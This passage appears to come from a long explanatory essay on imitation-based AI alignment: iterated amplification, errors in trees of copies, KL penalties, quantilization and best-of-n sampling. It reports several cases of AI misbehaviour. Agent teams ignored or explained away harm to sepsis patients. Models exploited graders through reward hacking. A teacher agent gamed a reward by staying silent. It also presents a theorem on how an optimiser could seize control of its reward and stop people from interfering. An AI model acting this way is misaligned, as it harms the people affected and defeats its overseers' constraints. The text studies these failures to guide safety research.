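Each further level makes the tree about five times as large, so running it for every question soon becomes impractical. Christiano's practical proposal, iterated amplification, is to train a single model to give the group's answers without running the group. Ajeya Cotra's summary of the proposal, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), divides it into two alternating steps. In amplification, a person works with many copies of the current model. In distillation, engineers train a faster model to imitate what they produce together.

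A round begins with a model that already imitates Omar fairly well. Omar splits a question into parts, gives each part to a copy of the model, and combines the copies' answers into one. The engineers record the question and the final answer. After many questions, the engineers train a new model to produce the final answer directly from the question. In the next round, Omar works with copies of the new model, each of which can do roughly what he and the earlier copies did together.

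If Omar consults five copies each time and the training is perfect, the model after $n$ rounds imitates a group of $(5^n - 1)/4$ people. The first round produces a model of Omar alone, because he has no useful helpers yet. The fourth round produces a model of the 156-person tree, and the tenth produces one of a group of about 2.4 million.

Cotra compares this cycle to how AlphaGo Zero learned Go. That program searched through continuations to find better moves than its neural network would have chosen, then trained the network to predict the result of the search. But iterated amplification has no independent check on its progress like the rules of Go. The only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and combines the results.

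Unlike reward inference, iterated amplification doesn't require the designer to model human rationality, because people make the value judgements themselves when they combine answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that inferring goals for tasks beyond human ability would require a model of human thought good enough to predict what people would prefer if they had fewer limitations, and that behaviour can't identify such a model. However, iterated amplification corrects only the mistakes that the person would notice with more time and help. For example, if Omar would trust a misleading credit report however long he thought about it, a million copies of him would trust it too.

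The proposal depends on three separate claims: that a group of copies can solve problems that one copy can't, that the group keeps the original person's good intentions, and that training transfers both the ability and the intentions to the faster model.

### Whether a group can do what one person can't

Christiano and colleagues tested the training method on five puzzles. In one, a model is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where a given item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. To find the item's position after 32 shuffles, the system answers two smaller questions, first where the item is after 16 shuffles and then where an item starting from that position would be after 16 more.

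The model began by answering at random. It first learned the answers for two or three shuffles, because those questions need no help from the model, and then used them to learn longer sequences. It learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Training on the correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question.

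However, a hand-written program split these puzzles, and the programmers already knew how to do it. The experiment shows that a model can learn from its own amplified answers without the process breaking down. It did not test whether people can divide up real problems. Ought, a non-profit, set out to gather evidence on this in a project called factored cognition. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cite Ought's work from 2020 and still call it an open question how far natural tasks can be split.

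Wu and colleagues, including Christiano, tried summarising books, a real task with an obvious way to split it. Their system cut a book into short passages, summarised each one, then summarised groups of those summaries until one summary covered the whole book. The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, while the training books averaged over 100,000. Splitting the task also helped the human teachers, who could judge one step without reading the book. Collecting the same kind of data from people who had read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

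The researchers then asked people to read 40 popular books from 2020 and rate summaries of them from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received these scores too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events.

Some of the errors came directly from splitting the task. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the model summarised this as a proposal of marriage. It was an invitation to dance, as the rest of the chapter makes clear, but the model wasn't given the rest of the chapter. Other information gets lost when the summaries are themselves summarised. A novel may show two friends growing to resent each other through dozens of small remarks, none of which is important enough for a chapter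 summary. If each remark had a 20% chance of surviving each of three rounds of summarising, fewer than 1 in 100 would reach the final summary.

Imitation alone also didn't produce the best results. The largest model trained only to imitate people's summaries did clearly worse than one that also learned from people's comparisons of summaries, though the second model also had more data. The imitation-only model's best-rated summary of Barack Obama's memoir mentions a woman named Laura who has advanced cancer but never explains who she is.

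Groups of AI agents can do much more now. The roughly 60 copies of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis bound are good evidence that coordinated copies can be useful, at least in mathematics. But Claude isn't a copy of a person, and Anthropic's account doesn't show how much using a group helped.

Yudkowsky doubted in 2018 that copies of people could get very far this way. In his example, each copy works for one day, starting with arithmetic and learning some algebra by the evening. He asked how a series of such workers could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, one that nobody can grasp without calculus. He thought they could do it only by carrying out the steps of a program they didn't understand. Christiano agreed that a group can't do better than one person who thinks for as long as they like. But he expected a group to reach good enough answers eventually, even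 if each person had little time, and he wanted to settle the disagreement with experiments on simpler tasks.

The problem may be worse for insights that come to people suddenly. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. A commenter on the post argued that people can't see how their own minds search for ideas, so they can't divide that search among helpers. Christiano replied that if reinforcement learning can produce creative behaviour, amplification can too. The group would explore a small part of the possibilities, a model would learn to predict what the group finds, and the next group would use that model to look further. He conceded that the difficult part is keeping the search itself from becoming dangerous.

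### How errors add up in a tree

Suppose each of the 156 workers has a 1% chance of making an error, and the errors are independent. The chance that nobody errs is

$$0.99^{156} = 0.21$$

With two more levels, the tree has 3,906 workers and almost no chance of an error-free run.

As a remedy, another commenter on the prize post suggested having several workers answer the same question and taking a majority vote. If three copies answer each question, the majority is wrong with probability $3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3$, or about 0.0003. The chance that all 156 votes are right is then $0.9997^{156}$, or about 95%, but this takes 468 workers.

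But voting doesn't remove the mistakes that Omar makes consistently, because all his copies share them. The table compares different mixtures of random slips, which vary from copy to copy, and shared errors, which every copy makes when it gets the same question. Each worker's total error rate is always 1%:

| Source of the errors | No errors, one worker per question | No wrong votes, three workers per question |
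|---|---|---|
| Random slips only | 21% | 95% |
| Half slips, half shared errors | 21% | 45% |
| Shared errors only | 21% | 21% |

These figures still assume that errors on different questions are unrelated. At the other extreme, a single misconception might make all 156 workers wrong in 1% of runs and none of them wrong in the other 99%. The average would still be 1.56 errors per run, but when the errors occurred, nobody in the tree would notice. This is probably less safe than scattered errors, which leave some workers who can catch them.

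The effect of an error also depends on whether workers can tolerate a wrong answer from below. With independent errors, if every worker needs all five answers to be right, the final answer is right 21% of the time. If every worker can tolerate one wrong answer out of five, the final answer is right about 98.9% of the time, and adding levels hardly lowers this. The shuffling puzzle needs every answer to be right, and Christiano and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly with each level. An error probably matters less in a decision about a shipping company, since Omar may notice that one valuation of the fleet doesn't fit the rest.

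Size also makes rare failures more common. Suppose Omar gives in to pressure once in 100,000 decisions. If he decides 50 cases on each of 250 working days a year, that happens about once every eight years. A 156-worker tree that handles 1,000 applications a day makes 156,000 decisions, so on average a copy gives in between one and two times a day. Each copy is as trustworthy as Omar, but the bank depends on the tree to contain the copies' lapses. The small errors that build up when an imitator acts for a long time would add to these lapses.

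### Whether the group keeps the person's intentions

Suppose the director's brother applies for his loan, and the Omar at the top asks his copies about income, repayment history, the value of the property, the legal documents and the insurance. Every copy answers honestly, but none has a reason to ask whether the applicant is related to a director, so the group approves a loan that Omar would have refused if he had read the whole file.

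Yudkowsky made this point more generally in his 2018 criticism, using the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The man's taste in restaurants doesn't affect which restaurants the answers recommend. Similarly, a group of good people could run a program by hand without any of them understanding it, and their goodness would not affect what the program did.

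Christiano accepts that a group of well-meaning workers can pursue a harmful aim, but he argues that harmful aims come from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever plan gets the highest score. He wants to start with workers who don't optimise in these ways, combine them in ways that increase ability without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), he uses making toast as an example. A worker who asks only for the fastest way to make toast invites a careless search, so the worker should ask about possible drawbacks at the same time. Anyone who works backwards from a goal and arrives at "make sure the user can't stop me" should recognise that step as bad and drop it.

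Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argued in that post that splitting tasks may destroy the judgement this relies on. Translators know far more about a language than they can explain. They can use this knowledge when they read a whole sentence, but not if each of them sees only one word and a list of instructions. Dai thinks that being helpful and leaving the user in control depend on the same kind of knowledge, which a worker who sees only a fragment of a request can't apply.

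A designer could avoid this by giving each worker a large piece of the task. But a worker who reads long and unusual messages is easier to manipulate, and a copy may have weaknesses nobody has found in the original. Christiano therefore considered limiting each worker to small pieces, so that it would need to handle only about a billion different questions. He accepted that the group would lose some of the person's abilities, but hoped it could relearn them from outside sources, including other people.

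Dai expected such a group to be too literal and to miss ambiguities. Learning from outside people wouldn't solve this, because the group would again have to choose between long conversations, which risk manipulating them, and narrow questions, which miss what they know. Dai's example was a system that is asked to make money and hacks a bank, unaware that its user would object. Christiano classed this as incompetence and thought a capable system would avoid it. His main concern was a system that hides the hack because it knows the user would object. The distinction helps in deciding what the method has to guarantee. Dai's post won $5,000, the largest share of Christiano's prize.

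Another $3,000 went to Eric Langlois, who argued that giving each worker only a small piece may not even protect the group from manipulation. Workers who pass simple messages to one another can together carry out any computation, just as simple parts make up a computer. An attacker might therefore find an input that makes the group run a program the attacker chose, while each worker sees only an innocent step. William Saunders added that limiting what workers see could make such an attack harder to notice. For example, Omar might find nothing odd on any single page of a forged set of shipping accounts that would seem odd to him if he read it all.

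### Evidence from teams of AI agents

No one has built a large group of accurate copies of a person, but researchers can test groups of identical AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to try to catch at least 95% of cases while spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget would cover treatment for only 14.

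The single agent wrote the whole program. In the team, a manager split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the two least capable. In a second task, the agents had to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. Good behaviour by one agent was therefore a poor predictor of how a team of the same agents would behave, as was the team's behaviour on a different task.

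Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data. When they noticed that it endangered patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Differences in whether any agent tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but explained the gap in the news task less well.

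Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. A similar remedy worked in a third set of tasks, where teams wrote consulting proposals.

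This is awkward for Christiano's approach, because the remedy gives one agent a view of the whole system, and the protection against manipulation depends on every worker seeing only a small part of it. The Omar at the top could ask one copy to look for dangers in the overall plan, but that copy would need to see enough of the plan to recognise them, which would make it easier to mislead.

However, Claude agents are an imperfect stand-in for copies of a person. Their developer trained them to follow instructions closely, which may make them unusually reluctant to go beyond an assigned task. Omar might complain to the manager. He might also say nothing, because Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffusion of responsibility from research on people, including studies of bystanders who fail to help in emergencies and of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. The team was also organised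 differently from HCH. Its manager could read the code but not edit it, whereas the person at the top of HCH writes the final answer. And because the tasks forced a choice between safety and cost, the gaps measure a change in priorities under pressure, which may be a different size in ordinary work. The study shows that agents with identical training can lose their caution when they divide up a job, but it doesn't show how much caution copies of Omar would lose.

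### Whether training preserves the ability and the intentions

Even if the tree of copies behaved well, the bank would use the fast model trained to imitate it. Christiano and colleagues note that this model generally won't work the way the tree does. It learns only from questions and final answers, so it may reach those answers by a different method. They count this as an advantage, because solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than splitting it up. But the bank therefore can't assume that the model contains anything like 156 Omars. Krueger's worry that an imitator might learn to plan without human limits is stronger here, because the group's answers no longer show one person's limits.

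Losses can also accumulate. If each round of training preserved 98% of the cases in which the previous system would have refused a corrupt loan, and nothing restored the rest, about 82% would remain after ten rounds. Omar takes part in every round and might restore some of the lost refusals, but only if he notices they are missing. Cohen raised a related problem in the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*. If the real person always acts as the manager, training gets no new examples of them doing smaller jobs, such as making a good spreadsheet for the manager to read. Cohen preferred a group of copies that could reorganise itself and would ask the real person about any kind of task when the answer was likely to be informative.

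Yudkowsky considered exact imitation the most promising part of Christiano's idea. An exact copy of a good person has that person's good qualities and no hidden behaviors of its own, which no amount of training on scores can guarantee. Suppose engineers reward a system for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that the program solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else, such as secretly sending radio signals. An exact imitation of an honest programmer wouldn't add the signals, but an imitation that people merely can't tell apart from the programmer might, if they couldn't detect the signals.

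Yudkowsky thought that exact imitation would require a system more capable than the people it imitates, just as a person can outthink a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. The designers would therefore need a very powerful and possibly dangerous AI before they could build the safe one. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible and said he didn't rely on it. He hoped to train imperfect imitators that make plenty of mistakes but never pursue harmful aims. In each round, the group would be more capable than the model it was training, so it could inspect that model's reasoning and look for situations in which the model would behave badly. He said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either kind of checking proved impossible.

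A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* thought dangerous AI would arrive before accurate copies of people. An imitator has to reproduce irrelevant quirks, such as which pictures bring back which memories, while a system that pursues a goal can ignore them. Cohen replied that a system trying to take over the world would also need a detailed model of how people think, to outwit them. The commenter accepted this for the sake of argument, but answered that such a system would need only a rough idea of what people value, whereas a safe copy would have to get their values right.

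Speed matters for the same reason, because developers who find the safe method too slow may choose another. Christiano told Yudkowsky that running even ten times slower than competing systems would almost certainly doom the approach. Having three copies vote on every question would triple the computation, which is nearly a third of that tenfold limit, unless a single model could be trained to give the majority's answer.

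## Optimising on top of an imitator

Chatbot developers already use a faster method than a tree of copies. They train a model to imitate human text, then optimise it for a reward inferred from people's judgements of its answers. The resulting model is part imitator and part maximiser, and its safety depends largely on how far the optimisation moves its behaviour from that of the people it learned from.

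### One objective for both methods

The language model that developers start from imitates a very large population. They fit a reward model $r$ to people's choices between pairs of answers, using the Boltzmann model for two options, so $r$ absorbs any bias in the choices. They then train the chatbot's policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot|x)\big)$$

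Here $x$ is the user's request, $y$ is an answer and $\hat\pi$ is the imitator that training started from. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the chatbot becomes more likely to give answers that have a low probability under the imitator. KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and $\lambda$ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat.

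The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy trained only to maximise the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give another. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring answer, over and over, even if the reward were perfectly accurate. With it, the best policy is

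$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\hat\pi(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the imitator as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If $\lambda$ is very large, the system is an imitator. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser.

Suppose a designer starts with the imitator that buys Ana doughnuts on 70% of days and optimises it for the reward inferred from her purchases, which puts a doughnut 0.85 units above a salad. The optimised system buys doughnuts on 72% of days with $\lambda = 10$, on 84% with $\lambda = 1$ and on over 99.9% with $\lambda = 0.1$. Because the reward and the imitator come from the same purchases, optimising only lowers the imitator's temperature. A chatbot's reward comes from separate comparisons, so optimising for it can correct the imitator's mistakes or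 add new ones.

A large enough error in the reward outweighs the penalty. Suppose Omar's imitator has a 0.1% chance of approving the loan to the director's brother, and the reward model wrongly scores approval 5 units above refusal. The optimised copy approves the loan 13% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 96% of the time with $\lambda = 0.5$.

Optimisation also can't fix anything the reward doesn't measure. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the imitator. If the reward model gives honest and corrupt approvals the same score, the optimised copy will produce them in the same ratio as the imitator did.

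### Choosing among a person's better actions

A designer can also leave the imitator unchanged and select from its outputs. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises one way to do this, quantilization, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to its original probability. For example, Omar's copy could draft 1,000 versions of a loan's terms, and the bank could rank them by expected profit and choose one of the top ten at random.

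With $q = 0.01$, no action becomes more than 100 times as probable as it was in the trusted distribution, because the quantilizer only discards the other 99% and scales up what is left. For any cost $C$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[C] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted}}[C]$$

The designer doesn't have to know what the harm would be. If one in a million of the copy's drafts would ruin the bank, the quantilizer picks a ruinous draft at most one time in 10,000. The rate would be that high if every ruinous draft ranked in the top 1%, which is quite possible, since reckless loans often look profitable. Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected reward.

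The same factor limits the benefits. If one draft in a million contains a brilliant idea, the quantilizer finds it at most once in 10,000 tries. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore expects such limited optimisation to sacrifice too much performance to be worthwhile.

The guarantee also weakens when a quantilizer makes a series of decisions. Three draws from the top 1% can make a particular sequence of actions a million ($100^3$) times as likely. Ranking whole plans instead of single steps avoids this, but is harder.

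Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. One task rewarded leaning forward, although the real aim was to hop a long way. In all three tasks, systems that maximised the flawed reward scored well on it but badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations was much better at hopping than plain imitation, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that a real quantilizer has only samples from the trusted distribution and copies the best of them imperfectly.

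A simpler method, best-of-$n$ sampling, draws $n$ answers from the imitator and keeps the one with the highest reward. An answer can win only if it is among the $n$, so choosing the best of 16 makes any answer at most 16 times as likely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the divergence from the imitator is at most

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

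which is 1.84 nats for $n = 16$. Researchers had often treated this formula as exact. It is nearly exact when the imitator rarely gives the same answer twice, but if there are only two equally likely answers, choosing the best of 16 moves the distribution by just 0.69 nats.

A limit on KL divergence protects much less against rare events than the selection method that produced it. The table takes an event that the imitator causes once in a million times:

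| Selection method | Divergence from the imitator | Highest chance of the event | Highest chance under any policy with that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | At most 1.84 nats | 0.0016% | 17% |
| Top 1% | 4.61 nats | 0.01% | 38% |

KL divergence is an average, so a policy can make one event vastly more likely and still keep the divergence low by changing little else. Best-of-16 sampling can't do this because it makes any event at most 16 times more likely.

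How much this matters depends on how wrong the reward can be about rare answers. Suppose the original model gives a certain answer one time in a billion, and the reward model scores that answer a million units too high. Raising the answer's probability to 0.1% adds 1,000 units to the average reward but increases the KL divergence from the original model by only about 0.013 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors aren't rare enough, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future rewards may not.

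Mild selection can still go too far. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that with best-of-$n$ and similar methods, true quality inevitably rises at first and then falls as selection gets stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to prevent the fall by lowering the scores of answers whose reward estimates are uncertain.

### Close to the copy but far from the person

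All these limits compare the final system with the distribution it samples from. If that distribution is an imperfect copy of Omar, they don't limit how much more often the system makes a mistake than Omar himself would. A quantilizer using the top 1% can take an action up to 100 times as often as the distribution it samples from. If it sampled from Omar's actual behaviour, it would never take an action that he would never take. But if the copy would take that action once in 1,000 times, the quantilizer could take it one time in ten.

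Cohen and Hutter, with Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, develop this objection in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They begin with a counterexample that takes one line to prove. Suppose Omar never approves loans to directors' relatives, and his imitator approves 0.5% of them. Let the optimised policy be identical to the imitator. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{Omar}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) = \ln\frac{1}{0.995} \approx 0.005, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{optimised}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) = 0$$

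but the divergence of the optimised policy from Omar is infinite, because it sometimes does what he never does. The 0.5% could be any positive number, so two divergences can be as small as anyone likes while the third, which is the one that matters for safety, is infinite.

The problem comes from the direction of the divergence. Ordinary training pushes the imitator to give a high probability to everything the person does, but puts much less pressure on it to rule out what the person doesn't do. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) studies learners that aim for a small divergence in the other direction, from imitator to teacher. A finite divergence in that direction would rule out this counterexample, but measuring it requires the probability that the teacher would have taken each of the imitator's actions. Engineers can calculate these probabilities if the teacher is another model, but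 Omar couldn't tell them his.

KL divergence is still a better choice than some alternatives. If a policy has a finite divergence from the imitator, anything impossible for the imitator is also impossible for the policy. Total variation distance doesn't guarantee this. Cohen and his co-authors prove that if a designer limits that distance instead, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximise the flawed reward, even if the imitator is a perfect copy of the person. With a limit of 0.01, for example, the optimiser could commit fraud 1% of the time although Omar never would.

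### Why new situations leave a loophole

The counterexample shows that an optimiser could do something the person never would. The paper's main theorem shows that whenever something simple happens for the first time, the optimiser can do this with only a small penalty for departing from the imitator.

The theorem uses an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could predict the person's actions. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, which favours simple explanations, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the person's actions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is impossible to run in full, but it represents careful, open-minded reasoning.

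Suppose no customer has ever applied to the bank for a loan in a foreign currency. An added instruction can make any program that predicts Omar switch, once such an application arrives, to predicting a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. If the instruction takes $\Delta$ bits, the altered program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. The two programs make identical predictions until the first such application, so nothing Omar does before then can change the ratio of their weights.

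Every program has an altered version like this. When the foreign application arrives, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that predict the high-reward plan. An optimiser that follows the plan is at most $2^{\Delta}$ times as likely as the imitator to take any course of action, so its divergence satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{optimised}\,\|\,\text{imitator}) \le \Delta\ln 2, \qquad \Delta = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi)$$

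(The theorem as printed divides by $\ln 2$, which gives a looser limit.) $K$ of an object is the length of the shortest program that describes it. $U$ is the reward to maximise and $E$ is the new event. The last term describes a number that determines when the program stops searching for a better plan. This number is the target reward $v$ multiplied by $\xi$, the probability that the imitator assigned to everything that has happened so far. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search.

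This limit doesn't depend on how Omar behaves or how long the plan runs. If the added code takes 1,000 bits, the divergence is at most 693 nats. That would be too much for one short answer, but over a million tokens it averages less than 0.001 nats per token. The optimiser can also imitate Omar perfectly until the event, which adds no divergence, and save its whole allowance for afterwards.

This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's view that pure imitation is probably safe. A pure imitator draws its actions at random, so it would start a plan with a weight of $2^{-1000}$ about once in $10^{301}$ opportunities, whereas an optimiser searches for such plans because they score well.

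The theorem is worrying only if pursuing near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and his co-authors think it often would be, since a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of whatever issues the reward and stopping people from interfering. They assume that the agent is clever enough to find such a strategy and that no safe strategy earns as much reward.

More recordings of Omar would help, but very slowly. Some simple events would appear in the new recordings and no longer be unprecedented. The simplest remaining event would then take longer to describe, which raises the penalty for using the loophole. But Cohen and his co-authors prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the event of reaching a particular time step. Very large round numbers such as $10^{100}$ have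 short descriptions, so there is always a future time step that is simple to describe.

That proof allows the event to happen so late, for example at step $10^{100}$, that it would not matter to any real bank. The practical version of the claim rests on experience. Cohen and his co-authors point out that self-driving cars keep encountering road conditions that are missing from even very large datasets, and a bank regularly encounters new products, laws and kinds of fraud.

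### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and his co-authors tested whether a real model has the same weakness, using Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had learned only to predict text. One copy played a student in a written conversation, and they trained an agent to play the teacher, with Mixtral's predictions as the imitator. Another program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded. The agent was trained to get the highest total score before the conversation reached 256 tokens.

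The usual per-token penalty didn't work well. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a fixed total divergence per conversation. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

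The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, so a conversation of empty lines collects many half-points quickly. The teacher used much of its allowance of nats on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none. The same agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. The agents with 10 nats used nearly all of them on the same strategy but carried it out less reliably.

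GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Doubling the length of the conversation without increasing the budget halved the average divergence per token. Silence was about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with a budget of 20. A developer who monitors only the divergence per token could therefore mistake a worse policy for a safer one.

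With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can be made certain to do something that Mixtral would do in roughly one of every 22,000 conversations ($e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$). Cohen and his co-authors doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human teachers than from Mixtral, as in the counterexample. Their guess is reasonable, but they didn't measure how often such transcripts occur in Mixtral's training data.

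The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an optimiser can push a predictor into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, and that staying in the pattern carries little penalty. It doesn't show that high-reward strategies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The agent also didn't wait for a new event, and the harm was limited to a teacher being rude.

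### Avoiding anything the person might never do

The proposed remedy is to measure divergence from Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator. Because it uses the lowest probability that any leading model gives an action, it never exceeds the person's own probability as long as the true model is among them. Lowering the probabilities in the second place of a KL divergence can only raise it, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{optimised}\,\|\,\text{person}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\text{optimised}\,\|\,\text{cautious imitator})$$

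If the system's divergence from the cautious imitator stays within a budget, its divergence from the person does too. Take the earlier case in which the leading models gave Omar a 90% and a 60% chance of approving an application, and suppose the first is right. A policy that always approves diverges from Omar by $\ln(1/0.9) = 0.11$ nats and from the cautious imitator by $\ln(1/0.6) = 0.51$ nats. If a policy might take an action that Omar would never take, its divergence is infinite, so no finite budget allows it.

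The same reasoning restores the quantilizer's guarantee. If the quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as the cautious imitator to take an action, it is also at most 100 times as likely as Omar to take it.

The drawback is that the system can't always act. The cautious imitator's probabilities in this example add up to only 0.7, so a policy that decides every such case alone diverges by at least $\ln(1/0.7) = 0.36$ nats. If its budget is smaller than that, the system has to leave some cases to Omar. Cohen and his co-authors say the change makes the system avoid anything the person might never do, instead of only what the person is known never to do.

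They don't test the remedy, because nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model. Training several networks and using the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a step towards it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, since the networks might all miss the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to a person limits what a superhuman system could achieve. A cure for malaria might need steps that no human researcher would think of, and this method penalises such steps.

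### Whether real networks have the loophole

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that networks trained to imitate experts at robot control became more certain of their predictions in situations unlike the demonstrations. This closes the loophole in one way, because the penalty for departing from an overconfident imitator is large. If both policies choose an action from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, a difference of 1 unit between their averages gives a penalty of $1/(2\sigma^2)$, which is 0.5 nats for $\sigma = 1$ and 50 nats for $\sigma = 0.1$. But the penalty then keeps the system close to the imitator's guess in the situations where that guess is poor. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable, and that imitators that became less certain away from the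 demonstrations worked much better.

Language models learn from far more varied data, and Mixtral's tendency to continue a silence suggests they are closer to the open-minded case. A participant in the forum discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* guesses that the KL penalty works mostly on sentences, so it would keep a chatbot's prose natural but do little to restrain a long-term plan that the chatbot explained in ordinary English.

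Tests from 2026 measure a more common problem, reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting errors in the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model to please a weaker AI judge, with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Checks with a stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every weight. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited its grader 49.8% of the time. A strong KL penalty cut this to zero, but the model's accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of its level before training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that when the best policy is far from the safe one, often no penalty strength both stops the hacking and keeps the gains.

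These results fit the view that a KL penalty gives a poor trade-off between safety and usefulness, but they don't directly test the theorem, which concerns a first encounter with something new. The models exploited flaws they had encountered repeatedly in training.

Cohen and his co-authors wrote that all leading language models used such a penalty, but many developers have since dropped it. In *Lecture 10* of an online course on training language models, Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up learning and that recent Kimi models don't use one either. He attributes the change to the growing use of rewards a program can verify, such as whether code passes its tests, which are much harder to exploit than a learned reward model. The bank can't use such rewards because it has no program to verify that a loan is honest.

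Dropping the penalty doesn't necessarily make a model move far from its starting point. Shenfeld et al. (2026), in *RL's Razor*, found that when several policies solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts tends to reach one with a small KL divergence from the original model. This helps the model keep its old abilities. But a small divergence doesn't ensure that the model avoids actions that the person would never take and the original model would take only rarely, because raising those actions from very unlikely to fairly likely can also add very little to the KL divergence.
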